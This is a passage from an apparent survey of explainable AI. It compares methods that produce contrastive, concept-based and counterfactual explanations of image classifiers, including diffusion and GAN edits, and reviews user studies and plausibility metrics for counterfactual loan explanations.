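| Regions marked by SCOUT | 95% |
| Whole photographs | 77% |
| Random regions | 60% |

Students shown random regions scored low, so highlighting alone did not help, and the choice of region mattered. But Wang and Vasconcelos do not report how many students took part, and they tested only one pair of species, so the result depends heavily on whether SCOUT happened to mark a good place. They also had no group with ordinary heat maps, so the experiment can't show whether students benefited from the comparison with the other species or would have learned as much from any sensible highlight that drew attention to the bird's head.

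Vandenhende and colleagues used 155 pairs of species to avoid relying on a single pair. Their 25 participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The researchers hid the birds' names, since a name like "red-headed woodpecker" would reveal the answer. For each pair, participants studied ten explanations, with everything outside the marked regions blurred, then classified ten photographs. All three methods used the same classifier and photographs.

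| Source of the marked regions | Randomly chosen photographs | Photographs chosen to favour matching |
|---|---|---|
| Vandenhende and colleagues | 80.5% | 82.1% |
| Goyal and colleagues | 76.7% | 64.3% |
| SCOUT | 77.4% | 62.8% |

On randomly chosen photographs, learners were about three to four points more accurate with the new method than with the others. Vandenhende and colleagues give no significance test, so chance may explain some of the difference. For the second column, they deliberately selected photographs on which their method matched body parts much better than the older ones did. Accuracy with the new method barely changed, but accuracy with the older methods fell by more than 12 points. This drop is good evidence that comparing a wing with a head confuses learners. Because of how the photographs were selected, the second column is not a fair comparison of the methods in general,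 and Vandenhende and colleagues do not claim that it is.

The study had no group without explanations, so we can't tell whether any of the three methods taught more than plain photographs would have. Participants also saw only the first swap for each pair of photographs, which on average is not enough to change the label, so they were learning from contrastive explanations rather than complete counterfactual ones.

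A student who scores 95% on identifying warblers may still not know which photographs the classifier gets wrong. Goyal and colleagues' classifier mislabelled about one test photograph in five. To predict those mistakes, the student would need to know how the classifier responds when a wing spot is hidden or a bird turns its head, which the lessons did not cover.

### From regions to concepts

A marked region shows where two birds differ but not how. If both explanations highlight the beak, a birdwatcher still has to guess whether its colour, length or shape mattered.

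Vandenhende and colleagues tried to fill this gap by adding words. They trained a separate program to recognise attributes such as "hooked beak" or "striped wing", and used it to find the attribute that contributed most to the change in the classifier's decision. For a sacred kingfisher and a stork-billed kingfisher, the swap changed the colour of both the beak and the forehead, and according to the program, the beak's colour contributed more. Over many pairs, the attribute it picked was a real difference between the two species 74.5% of the time, compared with 67.0% when it started from Goyal and colleagues' swaps and 46.7% when it started from SCOUT's regions.

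*CoCoX* (Akula, Wang and Zhu, 2020) explains a classifier's decision using concepts, which are visual features that people can recognise, such as stripes or pointed ears. It searches for the smallest set of concepts that would have to be added to an image or removed from it for the classifier to give the foil label. Akula and colleagues call this set a fault-line, a term from psychology for the features people focus on when they imagine an alternative.

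In a follow-up paper, the program adds stripes to change "dog" to "thylacine" (an extinct striped marsupial) and removes bumps to change "toad" to "frog". To change "goat" to "sheep", it adds wool and removes the beard and horns. So if a user asks why the label is "goat" rather than "sheep", the answer is that the animal has a beard and horns but no wool.

The follow-up paper, *CX-ToM* (Akula, Wang and colleagues, 2021), also describes how the program finds these concepts. The program collects the image regions that most affect the classifier's scores and groups those that the network represents similarly. Each group becomes a concept. The program then measures how sensitive each class score is to each concept, and keeps the concepts that matter for the fact or the foil. Finally, it searches for a small set of concepts to add or remove. The search changes the network's internal numbers, so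 the program doesn't have to generate an image of a goat with wool. A penalty on the total size of the changes leaves most concepts untouched, as the same kind of penalty did in the loan example.

In the follow-up, the researchers deleted unclear concepts and explanations by hand because they could not find a way to automate this. They identified 57 concepts for 80 image classes.

The researchers then tested whether people could predict the classifier's labels, which the bird experiments had not tested. Participants studied 25 images with the classifier's labels and one type of explanation, then predicted its label for each of eight new images.

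| Explanation | Non-experts | People experienced in computer vision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.4% | 28.1% |
| Heat map (Grad-CAM, a common method) | 29.2% | 39.1% |
| Goyal and colleagues' swaps | 50.9% | 64.5% |
| Concepts to add or remove | 69.1% | 70.5% |

Those are very large differences, but each group had only 12 non-experts or 5 experienced people. Delaney and colleagues criticise the original CoCoX experiment, which had even smaller groups. It divided 60 non-experts and 20 experts among ten conditions, which left two experts in each. Each person was tested on five images, so the result for experts with CoCoX depended on ten answers. Delaney and colleagues think a design with ten conditions would need several hundred participants.

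They also suspect that the training favoured CoCoX. Participants apparently had to suggest an alternative label for each image, which is useful practice for learning from contrasts but perhaps not for learning from heat maps. Concepts may have had a further advantage in the follow-up, because a person had already removed the explanations that made no sense. The experiments justify further study of concepts but do not establish how much concepts help.

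More recent work has focused on computing concept-based explanations more exactly. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) applies Ignatiev and colleagues' fixing and changing sets to concepts instead of features. For example, if erasing both the beard and the horns changes the classifier's label from "goat", but erasing either one alone does not, the two form a changing set.

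Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026), in *Contrastive Concept Importance*, divide the gap between the fact's score and the foil's score among concepts, much as the formula for a linear classifier divides it among features. Their main example is a classifier that often confuses beagles with English foxhounds. A program extracted ten concepts from the network's response to beagle images. One mattered a lot for "beagle" in general but much less for the choice between the two breeds. Another counted towards "foxhound" in that choice, although an ordinary ranking would have listed it as important for "beagle".

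Visser and colleagues also measure each concept's effect on the two scores separately. Several concepts raised both the beagle and foxhound scores, so their effects largely cancelled out. They seem to represent general features of hounds. When the foil was a Rhodesian ridgeback, a breed the classifier confuses with beagles less often, more of the concepts clearly favoured "beagle". This suggests that the classifier confuses beagles with foxhounds because it has few concepts that distinguish them.

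To check the numbers, Visser and colleagues removed the two highest-ranked concepts from the network's internal description of an image and measured how much the gap changed. Across 202 pairs of classes, this changed the gap in the predicted direction more than removing two random concepts did, so the method captures something real about the classifier. But they did not test it on people, and the concepts are unnamed groups of similar image fragments, so a user has to work out what each group has in common.

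In the user study *Interactivity x Explainability* (2025), researchers showed 24 people mock-ups of heat maps, concept scores and other explanations of image classifiers. In one version, participants could change an attribute in the image and watch the explanation update, so they could test their own changes instead of seeing one picked by a program. The researchers used mock-ups to control what everyone saw, so the study can't show whether regions or concepts computed from a real classifier would help people understand it.

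## Altered images that change the classifier's answer

A program could alter the auklet photograph just enough to make the classifier answer "red-faced cormorant", then show the birdwatcher the result instead of marking a region of the original. The search that Wachter and colleagues designed for loan refusals can in principle find such an image, since it works on any list of numbers. But on photographs it tends to return a picture that looks exactly like the original.

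An image can be altered too slightly for anyone to see and still get a different label, because many tiny changes add up. Suppose a picture has 3,072 brightness values, each between 0 and 255, and a linear classifier scores "auklet" 20 points above "cormorant". Suppose also that changing any one value by 1 shifts the gap by 0.01 points, up or down depending on the pixel. If a program changes all 3,072 values by 1, each in the direction that favours "cormorant", the gap shrinks by 30.72 points and the label flips.

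The altered picture is an adversarial example, a slightly changed input that the classifier gets wrong. Researchers have made such examples since 2014, mostly to study how an attacker could fool a neural network. The picture is useless to the birdwatcher as an explanation, although it meets the definition of a smallest change that alters the label.

### Counterfactual explanation or adversarial example?

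Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, argue that counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are formally the same, because in both cases a program looks for the input closest to the original that gets a different label. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, identify conditions under which popular methods for generating the two are equivalent, and derive limits on how far apart their answers can be.

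If the calculation is the same, we need to know why "if your income had been £45,000" explains something and invisible noise does not. Wachter and colleagues gave two reasons. The first was that researchers who build adversarial examples use unsuitable distance measures, which favour tiny changes to many features. Browne and Swift reply with an experiment in which Su and colleagues changed only one pixel. The change was visible and in most cases produced some wrong label, but it still explained nothing. The second was that adversarial images are not possible worlds. Browne and Swift answer that classifiers still mislabel such images after someone prints them and photographs the prints with a cheap camera.

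They themselves think the difference lies in what the features mean to people. An applicant knows what income is, but the redness of one pixel means nothing to anyone. They conclude that a counterfactual explanation of an image's label needs features that people understand, which engineers might find inside the network. If one unit responded to hubcaps, for example, a program could report that the label would have been "car" instead of "building" had that unit been more active. They are not confident that networks contain many such units, since researchers have found a single unit that responds to cats, foxes and cars.

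Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, thinks counterfactuals and adversarial examples differ by definition. A counterfactual is the closest input with a different label, whether or not that label is right. An adversarial example only has to be fairly close to the original, but the classifier must mislabel it. A classifier that never made a mistake would have no adversarial examples, but it would still have counterfactuals, because we could redraw a 3 until it became a 9 and got the label "9". With a real digit classifier, changing the lower-left stroke of a 6 can turn it into a 5, whereas scattering dots around a 0 can get it labeled "5" even though it is plainly still a 0.

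Freiesleben also denies that adversarial examples are defined by meaningless features. A loan applicant could trick a bank's program by claiming two more pets than she has, even though the number of pets is a meaningful feature. And Goyal and colleagues' swaps between bird photographs seem to explain a label without any named concepts.

Although the perfect classifier shows that the definitions differ, Freiesleben's definition doesn't separate the changes that explain from those that don't. The entomologist's beetle already had the wrong label, "spider". If invisible noise changed that label to "beetle", the new label would be correct, so the altered photograph would not be an adversarial example, but she would still learn nothing from it. If drawing two thin lines beside another beetle's legs changed its label from "beetle" to "spider", the classifier would be wrong, so the altered photograph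 would be an adversarial example, but an engineer would learn from it that the classifier mistakes lines for legs. Browne and Swift's test seems better for explanation, because it depends on whether a person can make sense of the change.

Freiesleben reports a theory by Ilyas and colleagues that adversarial examples arise from patterns in the training data that do predict the label but that people don't use. If so, the noise on the auklet photograph shows fairly accurately what the classifier responds to, and a method that allows only natural-looking changes will miss some of it.

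Most researchers have accepted that drawback. Freiesleben's explanation for why photographs cause so much trouble is that nearly all possible arrangements of pixels show nothing recognizable, and the training photographs cover only a tiny part of the possibilities. The closest input with another label is therefore probably unlike anything in the training data, and the classifier's answers are unreliable on such inputs. This suggests the usual remedy, which is to confine the search to images that resemble real ones.

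### What must be present and what must be absent

Doctors describe a diagnosis partly by what they did not find. A patient with a cough, a cold and a fever could have flu or pneumonia, but without sputum or chills the diagnosis is probably flu. The symptoms that support the diagnosis are called pertinent positives, and the missing symptoms that would have changed it are called pertinent negatives. *Explanations based on the Missing* (Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues, 2018) applied both ideas to neural networks.

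The main example is a handwritten 3, drawn in white on black. The pertinent positive is a small set of the white pixels that the classifier still labels "3" when every other pixel is black. The pertinent negative is a short horizontal line missing from the top. If it were added, the classifier would label the image "5".

To find the pertinent negative, the program looks for the added pixels that make this total as small as possible:

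c × label loss + β × sum of changes + sum of squared changes + γ × reconstruction error

The numbers c, β and γ set how much each part counts. The two sums keep the added line short and faint. The label loss is the score for the original label minus the highest score for any other label, but it can't fall below −κ. Suppose the classifier gives the original 3 a score of 8 for "3" and 6 for "5", the next-highest label, so the loss is 2. If adding the line at the top changes the scores to 6 and 7, the difference is −1. With κ set to 0.5, the loss stops at −0.5, so making the new digit an even more convincing 5 doesn't reduce it further.

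The reconstruction error keeps the altered image realistic. It measures the difference between an image and the version rebuilt by an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress an image into fewer numbers and then rebuild it. An autoencoder trained on handwritten digits rebuilds digits well and scattered dots badly, so a large error suggests that the image doesn't look like a digit.

Dhurandhar and colleagues add a restriction that ordinary adversarial attacks lack. They look for pertinent negatives only by adding to the image, and for pertinent positives only by keeping parts of what is already there.

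A pertinent negative is a counterfactual explanation because adding it changes the label. A pertinent positive is a one-sided explanation. It is weaker than Ignatiev and colleagues' fixing sets because it produces the label only when the other pixels are blank.

As with the nearest change to a loan application, the new label may not be the foil the person had in mind. An engineer can target that foil by putting its score into the label loss. A harder problem is deciding what counts as absent in a colour photograph. Dhurandhar and colleagues suggest treating the most common pixel value as blank, but then turning an albatross's white throat black would count as an addition or a removal depending on the photograph's background.

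### Networks that draw the alternative

Researchers can use an autoencoder to penalise unrealistic images, or a generative network to produce realistic ones. The first type of generative network widely used for this was the generative adversarial network (GAN), which consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator produces images, and the discriminator learns to distinguish them from real ones. As the discriminator improves, the generator has to produce more realistic images.

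*GANterfactual* (Mertes, Huber and colleagues, 2022) used this approach to explain a classifier that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. Pneumonia mostly shows up as cloudy areas in the lungs. A heat map can mark these areas, but it can't show a patient that the cloudiness is what matters. An altered X-ray can show the same lungs without the cloudiness.

The method builds on an existing design, CycleGAN, which trains two generators at once. One turns X-rays of healthy lungs into X-rays of pneumonia, and the other does the reverse. The training penalises any difference between an original X-ray and the result of passing it through both generators in turn. If the first generator moved a rib, the second would have to move it back, so training favours leaving the ribs unchanged. Because each X-ray is compared with its own reconstruction, training doesn't require X-rays of the same person with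 and without pneumonia.

An ordinary CycleGAN learns how the two groups of X-rays differ, but it would not explain the classifier because its training doesn't involve the classifier. Mertes and colleagues point out that even a classifier that made no mistakes might use only some of those differences. They therefore added the classifier's decision to the training objective, so that the generators also have to produce images that the classifier gives the foil label.

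Altered images may still mislead people even when a discriminator checks that they look realistic. Suppose all the pneumonia X-rays came from one hospital that prints a small tag in the corner, and the classifier uses only the tag. The generator must add a tag to change "healthy" to "pneumonia", but it will probably add clouds as well to pass the discriminator. A patient who compared the two X-rays would notice the clouds and wrongly conclude that they had changed the classifier's answer.

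### Adding noise and removing it again

Most recent methods use diffusion models, which produce better images than GANs and are easier to train. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure, in which a program partly obscures the original image with random noise, then removes the noise step by step while steering the image towards the foil.

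For each pixel, adding noise means calculating

noisy value = √a × original value + √(1 − a) × noise

The number a starts near 1 and falls towards 0 as the program adds more noise. For example, if a pixel has the value 0.8 on a scale from −1 to 1, a is 0.64, and the random noise is −0.5, the noisy value is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.6 × (−0.5) = 0.34.

A diffusion model is a network trained on many images to predict the noise in a noisy one. If it correctly predicts −0.5 here, the program can reverse the calculation and recover (0.34 + 0.6 × 0.5) / 0.8 = 0.8. When the noise is heavy, the prediction can't be exact, so the model in effect fills in what is likely given its training images.

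To steer the result, the program asks the classifier how quickly the logarithm of the foil's probability would rise if the pixel became brighter. We can call this the slope. The program then adjusts the predicted noise:

guided noise = predicted noise − √(1 − a) × slope

With a slope of 0.2, the guided noise is −0.5 − 0.6 × 0.2 = −0.62, and the estimate of the clean pixel becomes (0.34 + 0.6 × 0.62) / 0.8 = 0.89. The pixel is brighter because brightness there makes the foil more likely. The program does this for all the pixels, removes a little of the noise, and repeats until none is left. At every step, the diffusion model pushes the image towards realism while the classifier pushes it towards the foil.

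Without further limits, the result might be a realistic photograph of a different bird. One safeguard is to start with only moderate noise, which erases details but leaves the outline. Another is to use the original image, from which the program can calculate the exact noise in the noisy pixel, here (0.34 − 0.64) / 0.6 = −0.5. In Oueslati and colleagues' method, the program marks the areas that most affect the desired outcome and uses the guided noise only there. Everywhere else it uses the exact noise, which returns the pixel to 0.8.

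Most classifiers are trained only on clean photographs, so their gradients are unreliable on noisy ones. The DiME method avoids this problem by estimating a clean image at every step, which takes about 1,800 steps for each explanation. Another method, DVCE, uses a second classifier trained to resist adversarial examples. When the two classifiers' gradients differ too much, DVCE corrects the first classifier's gradient using the second's.

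### Whose knowledge the edit reflects

Luu, Le and colleagues (2025) object to DVCE's use of that second classifier in *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion*. People look at an altered image to find out what the classifier being explained has learned, but some of what they see in a DVCE image may come from the second classifier.

Their own method doesn't use one. It uses a heat map to find the region that matters most for the fact, and leaves the rest of the photograph unchanged. It then repeatedly adds a little noise, removes it, checks the classifier's answer and adjusts the region to favour the foil. In one example, it changed the answer from "cougar" to "cheetah" by adding black stripes and spots to a cub's face, without altering the grass and rocks. On three pairs of animal classes, the classifier gave the foil label to at least 98% of the altered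 images. Each image took about 150 seconds to produce.

The diffusion model in this method, Stable Diffusion, generates images from text, and the program gives it a description of the foil class as it works. Stable Diffusion has been trained to draw cheetahs with spots, so although the classifier's gradients influence the result, the spots would probably appear even if the classifier recognised cheetahs by something else. Luu and colleagues checked some of the altered images with heat maps, which highlighted the edited features. This is some evidence that the classifier responds to the spots, but a heat map of a face can't separate the spots from the shape beneath them. Keeping the background fixed could also hide a classifier's reliance on the grass, as Zhang and colleagues' outlines could.

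Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, argue that researchers have paid too much attention to image quality and to keeping changes small. To them, it matters more that an image correctly shows what the classifier uses than that it looks good. They take three requirements from a 1993 paper on expert systems by Swartout and Moore. Fidelity means that the explanation describes what the classifier actually does. For understandability, only a few meaningful features should change. For sufficiency, there should be several different altered images, because a classifier may rely on more than one thing.

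To test fidelity, they train a copy of the classifier to give the same answers, starting from different random weights. If an altered image flips the original classifier's label but not the copy's, it has probably exploited an accident of the original's weights, as an adversarial example does. In one experiment, they added a copyright tag to photographs of faces so that the tag correlated with smiling, and trained a classifier to recognise smiles. They compared their own method, SCE, with three earlier diffusion methods.

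| Method | Altered images that flipped the classifier's label | Share of those that also flipped the copy's label | Errors removed after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 34.0% | 55.9% | 37.8% |
| DiME | 88.5% | 12.4% | 3.0% |
| FastDiME | 57.5% | 14.8% | 8.3% |
| SCE | 94.0% | 100.0% | 69.6% |

All four methods use a diffusion model to keep the image realistic, but most of the DiME and FastDiME edits that changed the classifier's answer did not change the answer of the copy used for testing. So a realistic edit can still be adversarial. SCE avoids this by training its own copy of the classifier, whose scores change more smoothly, and using that copy's gradients to guide its edits. The test may favour SCE somewhat, because all four methods were tested on a separate copy but only SCE used a copy to search for edits. The test also treats any quirk of the original classifier as noise, although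 an engineer about to use that classifier might want to know its quirks.

The last column is stronger evidence. A simulated user with perfect knowledge of which features should matter looked at the altered images and proposed new training data to correct the classifier. Retraining then removed 69.6% of the errors with SCE and 3.0% with DiME. SCE removed only 22% on microscope images in which every malignant sample came from one hospital and every benign one from another. A real user would not have perfect knowledge, so these figures show what information the images contain, not how much people would learn from them.

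SCE also produced two edits for a classifier that recognises blond hair. One darkened the hair, and the other changed features associated with the person's sex, such as by adding a beard. The second edit suggests that the classifier used those features as a shortcut.

Oueslati and colleagues built the steering into the diffusion model. A layer in the middle of the model represents named concepts such as "smiling" and "beard", and a user can switch one on or off before the model removes the noise. An outside classifier then tests whether the edit worked. Edits to smiles worked in 97.9% of cases, compared with 99.8% for an earlier diffusion method, but they made smaller changes and produced fewer glowing teeth.

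Then they asked both programs to add beards to women. The earlier method produced an image that the classifier labeled as bearded 74.8% of the time, often by pasting hair onto the face. The new method did so 1.3% of the time and mostly left the face unchanged. Oueslati and colleagues regard this as a strength, because the training photographs contain hardly any bearded women and the model's output reflects that. But it is a serious weakness for an auditor who wants to know whether a classifier relies on beards or on other signs of sex, because that test needs images of bearded women, which the new method rarely produces.

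The same tendency can mislead in a less obvious way. When a user switches the concept from female to male, the program removes make-up but keeps long hair, because some men in the training photographs have long hair. A viewer might conclude that the classifier uses make-up but not hair length, when the edit only shows which features tend to occur together in the photographs. The concept layer is also part of the generator, so a separate classifier may not use the same concepts.

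One way to separate the two kinds of knowledge is to measure how the classifier responds to each edit the generator makes. Kazimi, Allada and Yanardag (2024) do roughly this in *Explaining in Diffusion*. A language model that can read images lists features that might matter, a diffusion model adds or changes them one at a time in a set of photographs, and the program ranks the features by their effect on the classifier's scores. For a classifier that tells cats from dogs, adding a collar made "dog" much more likely, perhaps because collars were more common on dogs than on cats in the training photographs.

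This works only if each edit changes the named feature and nothing else. Fifty people rated how well the edits did this on a scale from one to five, and the average was about 3.2 for both birds and faces. Kazimi and colleagues acknowledge that unintended changes could distort the scores, and that this matters most for medical images. Thiagarajan, Thopalli and colleagues (2022) say in *Training calibration-based counterfactual explainers for deep learning models in medical image analysis* that irrelevant changes are especially likely when a classifier's stated probabilities poorly match how often it is right.

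### Can people see what the classifier relies on?

Mertes and colleagues tested their altered X-rays on people without medical training. Compared with two kinds of heat map, the altered X-rays gave participants significantly better mental models of the classifier (their ideas of how it works), and participants were more satisfied with them and trusted the system more. These results are encouraging, but pneumonia favours altered images because it shows up as a texture, which heat maps convey badly. A comparison with heat maps also can't show whether altered images are better than looking at some X-rays with the classifier's labels.

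Kazimi and colleagues also compared their method with others in a study of 35 people. Participants looked at an edited photograph of a bird and chose which of four features best explained the edit. They were right 88.4% of the time with the new method, 76.5% with StylEx, an older GAN method, and 53% with heat maps. But with the new method, the name of the feature appeared beside the photograph. The study shows that people can match a label to an edit, which is much easier than working out what a classifier does.

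Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, ran a much stricter test. They invented two animals made of blocks, Peeky and Stretchy, which differ in whether one pair of legs points inwards or outwards. They biased the training images so that Stretchies with ambiguous legs were more often red and Peekies more often blue, and so that the shape of the blocks correlated with the direction of the legs. The background and the animal's posture were unrelated to the label. Because a computer drew every image, the researchers could change one attribute at a time and measure how much the trained classifier relied on it.

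The classifier was an invertible network, one that can run backwards. It turns an image into a list of features z and calculates the score as w · z + b, where w is a list of weights and b is a constant. To raise the score, the program adds a multiple of w to the features and runs the network in reverse to turn them back into an image. If w were (3, 4), adding 0.2 × w would raise the score by 0.2 × (3² + 4²) = 5. The method uses no separate generator, so it largely avoids the problem of the image reflecting what a generator learned instead of what the classifier learned.

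The researchers recruited 240 people with academic degrees and analysed the answers of 192, after excluding those who had copied and pasted answers or badly misunderstood the task. One group saw rows of altered images that progressed from one animal to the other. A second saw unaltered images in a grid, sorted by the classifier's certainty. A third saw concepts that a program had extracted from the network, shown as highlighted regions. Everyone then said whether each of five attributes was relevant to the classifier.

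| Attribute | Relevant? | Correct with altered images | Correct with sorted grid | Correct with concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of legs | Yes | 100.0% | 85.9% | 45.8% |
| Colour of animal | Yes | 82.3% | 59.2% | 32.2% |
| Shape of blocks | Yes | 90.3% | 93.0% | 32.2% |
| Background | No | 79.0% | 95.8% | 18.6% |
| Posture | No | 71.0% | 70.4% | 32.2% |
| All five | | 84.5% | 80.8% | 32.2% |

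Overall, the altered images did not do significantly better than the grid (p = .441). This is a disappointing result for counterfactual explanations, because producing the grid requires only the classifier's scores for some images. The concepts did far worse than the 50% expected from guessing. Many participants expected the program to highlight a relevant feature completely and consistently, and it did not. Highlighting also can't separate colour from shape when both belong to the same blocks.

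Although the overall figure doesn't show it, people who saw altered images were better at recognising that the legs (p < .001) and the colour (p = .033) were relevant. People in an earlier study had found colour the hardest bias to detect with the grid. Sixt and colleagues had not planned these comparisons, but they corrected the p-values for the number of tests. Colour was hard to spot partly because it only made one animal more likely than the other. In every group, participants who expected a relevant feature to fit every image mostly missed it, because both Stretchies and Peekies could be blue.

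However, people who saw altered images were more likely to think wrongly that the background mattered (p = .033). The background did change slightly in these images, by about a tenth as much as the animal's colour. Of the 21 participants who mentioned this change, 12 took it as a sign that the background was relevant, and 9 decided it was too small to matter.

Those 12 made an understandable mistake. Changing only the background flipped the classifier's label in 2.6% of cases, not far below the 3.9% for the shape of the blocks. Sixt and colleagues counted shape as relevant and background as irrelevant because changes in shape tended to push the score in a consistent direction, while changes in the background pushed it either way at random. A viewer can't easily distinguish these two patterns by looking at a row of altered images.

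## What people accept as a plausible counterfactual

A counterfactual is plausible if people accept the changed input as realistic and meaningful. Asking people is slow and expensive, so researchers usually calculate a substitute measure. Delaney and colleagues cite a survey that found only about 7% of papers on counterfactual explanations tested competing methods on users. If the substitute measures don't match people's judgements, we can learn little from most published comparisons about which method people would prefer.

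### Three substitutes for plausibility

Delaney and colleagues sort the substitutes into measures of nearness, data fit and typicality. Nearness is the distance between the changed input and the original. Wachter and colleagues' search keeps this distance small. Data fit is how well the changed input matches the training data. Typicality is how closely it resembles a typical member of the foil class.

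These can conflict. Our loan applicant has an income of 40 and a debt of 15 (in thousands of pounds). Suppose the bank has approved only five people, whose incomes and debts are 45 and 10, 75 and 5, 80 and 5, 80 and 10, and 95 and 5. Their average income is 75 and their average debt is 7. The table compares three changed versions of her application, counting £10,000 of income or £2,000 of debt as a distance of 1.

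| Changed application | Distance from our applicant | Distance from the most similar approved person | Distance from the average approved person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income 50, debt 15 | 1 | 3 | 6.5 |
| Income 45, debt 10 | 3 | 0 | 4.5 |
| Income 75, debt 7 | 7.5 | 1 | 0 |

The bank would approve our applicant under any of the three counterfactuals. The nearest is an income of 50 with a debt of 15, although the bank has never approved anyone who owed more than 10. The one that best fits the data is an income of 45 with a debt of 10, which matches a real customer. The most typical is an income of 75 with a debt of 7, but to reach it she would have to nearly double her income and halve her debt.

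Researchers also have to decide how to calculate each measure. *CEL* (2026), a benchmark for comparing methods, defines plausibility as how well an input fits the training data, and calculates it with a statistical model that estimates the input's likelihood. Other researchers use the distance to similar training examples, which can give a different ranking.

### How people correct a misread digit

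Delaney and colleagues asked people to make counterfactuals themselves. They trained a neural network to recognise handwritten digits. It got 107 test images wrong, and they picked 50 of these. For each image, 42 computer science students saw the wrong label and the correct one, and edited the image with an on-screen pen and eraser. If the network had labelled a 5 as "3", for example, the students were asked to make changes "to help the program correctly label the image as a 5". In a small pilot, five other people edited 30 quick drawings of objects such as helicopters and pizzas.

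The researchers then ran four algorithms on the same images. Wachter and colleagues' method searches for the smallest change, and a second method adds pertinent negatives. The third, VLK, pulls the image towards typical members of the foil class while keeping the change small. The fourth, Revise, uses a generative network to produce the new image.

People made significantly larger changes to the digits than every algorithm except Revise. Their edited images also resembled typical members of the correct class more closely than any algorithm's. When the network mistook a drawing of a helicopter for a mushroom, people added rotor blades. Three of the algorithms changed a few pixels too faintly for anyone to notice, and Revise failed to produce an image.

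The results for data fit were less consistent. The network gave the correct label to people's edited digits with an average confidence of 94%, compared with 33% to 66% for the algorithms' images. But people's digits scored only 0.06 on a measure that compares each image with its nearest neighbours in the training data, while Revise's images scored 0.32 (higher is better).

Before making these comparisons, the researchers averaged everyone's edits of each image into one picture. Averaging can't have exaggerated the size of the edits, because the average picture is never further from the original than the individual edits are on average. It may have made the edits look more typical, since one person's odd strokes fade when averaged with 41 other versions.

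Half of the 42 students were instead told to make "the smallest possible changes needed". Their edits were significantly smaller than the other students' but still larger than the algorithms'. One possible reason is that the editing tool, as described, did not display the network's scores, so the students had to guess when they had changed enough. Delaney and colleagues suggest another reason, that people minimise changes in meaning rather than in pixels. A person would count adding a rotor blade as one change, however many pixels it covers.

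An edit meant to help a program is probably not the same thing as an explanation. Someone helping a program read a 5 would sensibly draw an unmistakable 5, but might explain to a colleague why the program read "3" by pointing to one small gap in a stroke. In the journal version of the paper, Delaney and colleagues themselves attribute the gap between people and algorithms to differences in "explanation goals". The study is good evidence of how people repair an image, but only indirect evidence of what they would accept from a program, because the students did not judge the algorithms' images.

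### Do the measures predict people's ratings?

In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) asked people to judge counterfactuals that the VLK algorithm generated for three classifiers. The classifiers predicted whether a mushroom was poisonous, which of seven obesity levels a person had, and whether a patient had heart disease. Each of the 167 participants rated 12 of the 85 counterfactuals for accuracy, understandability, plausibility, detail and satisfaction. The five ratings tended to rise and fall together, so the researchers averaged them into one quality score.

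They compared this score with seven standard measures using correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no straight-line relationship. Across all 85 counterfactuals, the trust score had the strongest correlation, at 0.307 (p = .004), which accounts for about 9% of the variation in quality. The trust score compares a counterfactual's distance from examples of its new class with its distance from the closest other class. The other six measures, which included nearness, closeness to the training data and the number of features changed, all had correlations weaker than 0.1.

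The measures that correlated with people's ratings varied by dataset. For mushrooms, several measures of the size of the change correlated negatively with the ratings (−0.38 to −0.64). For obesity, the trust score and two measures of how much the explanation covered correlated positively (0.37 to 0.52). For heart disease, no correlation was significant. Liedeker and colleagues conclude that people preferred small changes for mushrooms and fuller explanations for obesity.

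That conclusion depends on the direction of the rating scale. In the paper, 1 means "definitely yes" and 4 means "definitely no", and there is no mention of reversing the numbers. If the researchers did not reverse them, every correlation has the opposite meaning, and a better trust score went with a worse rating. The strength of the correlations is the same either way.

The study was also too small to reliably detect moderate correlations. With 25 to 30 counterfactuals per dataset, it had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.50 or stronger. Combining the datasets helps to detect weaker correlations, but opposite patterns for mushrooms and obesity may cancel out. The weak overall results show that none of the seven measures is a reliable substitute for asking people, but they don't show that people are indifferent to nearness.

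Combining several measures did not help much. Liedeker and colleagues tried all 127 possible combinations to predict satisfaction with the heart disease counterfactuals. With the best type of model, the most successful combination explained 33% of the variation in satisfaction, but the average combination explained only about 7%.

People's ratings are easier to predict from their other ratings. In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities*, Domnich, Veski and colleagues (2025) analysed 206 people's ratings of 30 counterfactuals. The best predictors of satisfaction were how feasible the suggested changes seemed and how much people trusted them to bring about the desired result. The ratings are partly related because someone who likes an explanation may give it high marks for everything. But it makes sense that feasibility matters, and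 none of the seven computed measures captures it.

### Changes people would be willing to make

What is feasible differs from person to person. In a pilot study for *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues, 2025), 20 people looked at 20 refused loan applications and, for each one, chose between two changes that would have led to approval. They chose the nearer change in 63.81% of cases, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

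This figure does not show how often nearness matches people's choices in general, because the researchers picked unusual pairs. In every pair, one change was nearer by ordinary distance, and the other was nearer after the researchers weighted each feature by how hard they thought it would be to change. Participants often disagreed with those weights. One participant would rather move from a private employer to a government job than borrow less.

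In the main study, the researchers therefore estimated separate weights for each of 41 people, from 25 choices that each person made in an interview. The weighted distance is

weighted distance = sum over features of weight × |change in the feature| / range of the feature

For our loan applicant, the income change had a scaled distance of 1 and the debt change had one of 2.5. If she finds it three times as hard to change her income as her debt, the distances become 3 and 2.5, and she would rather reduce her debt. In a second interview, participants chose between the nearest change by ordinary distance and one that was nearer by their own weights. They preferred the one based on their own weights 80.2% of the time.

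People also had limits on how large a change they would accept. The interviewer increased a suggested change step by step until the participant rejected it. One participant said that an income rise of more than 20% would require a new job. If our applicant had the same limit, she could reach £48,000, so advice to earn £50,000 would not help her.

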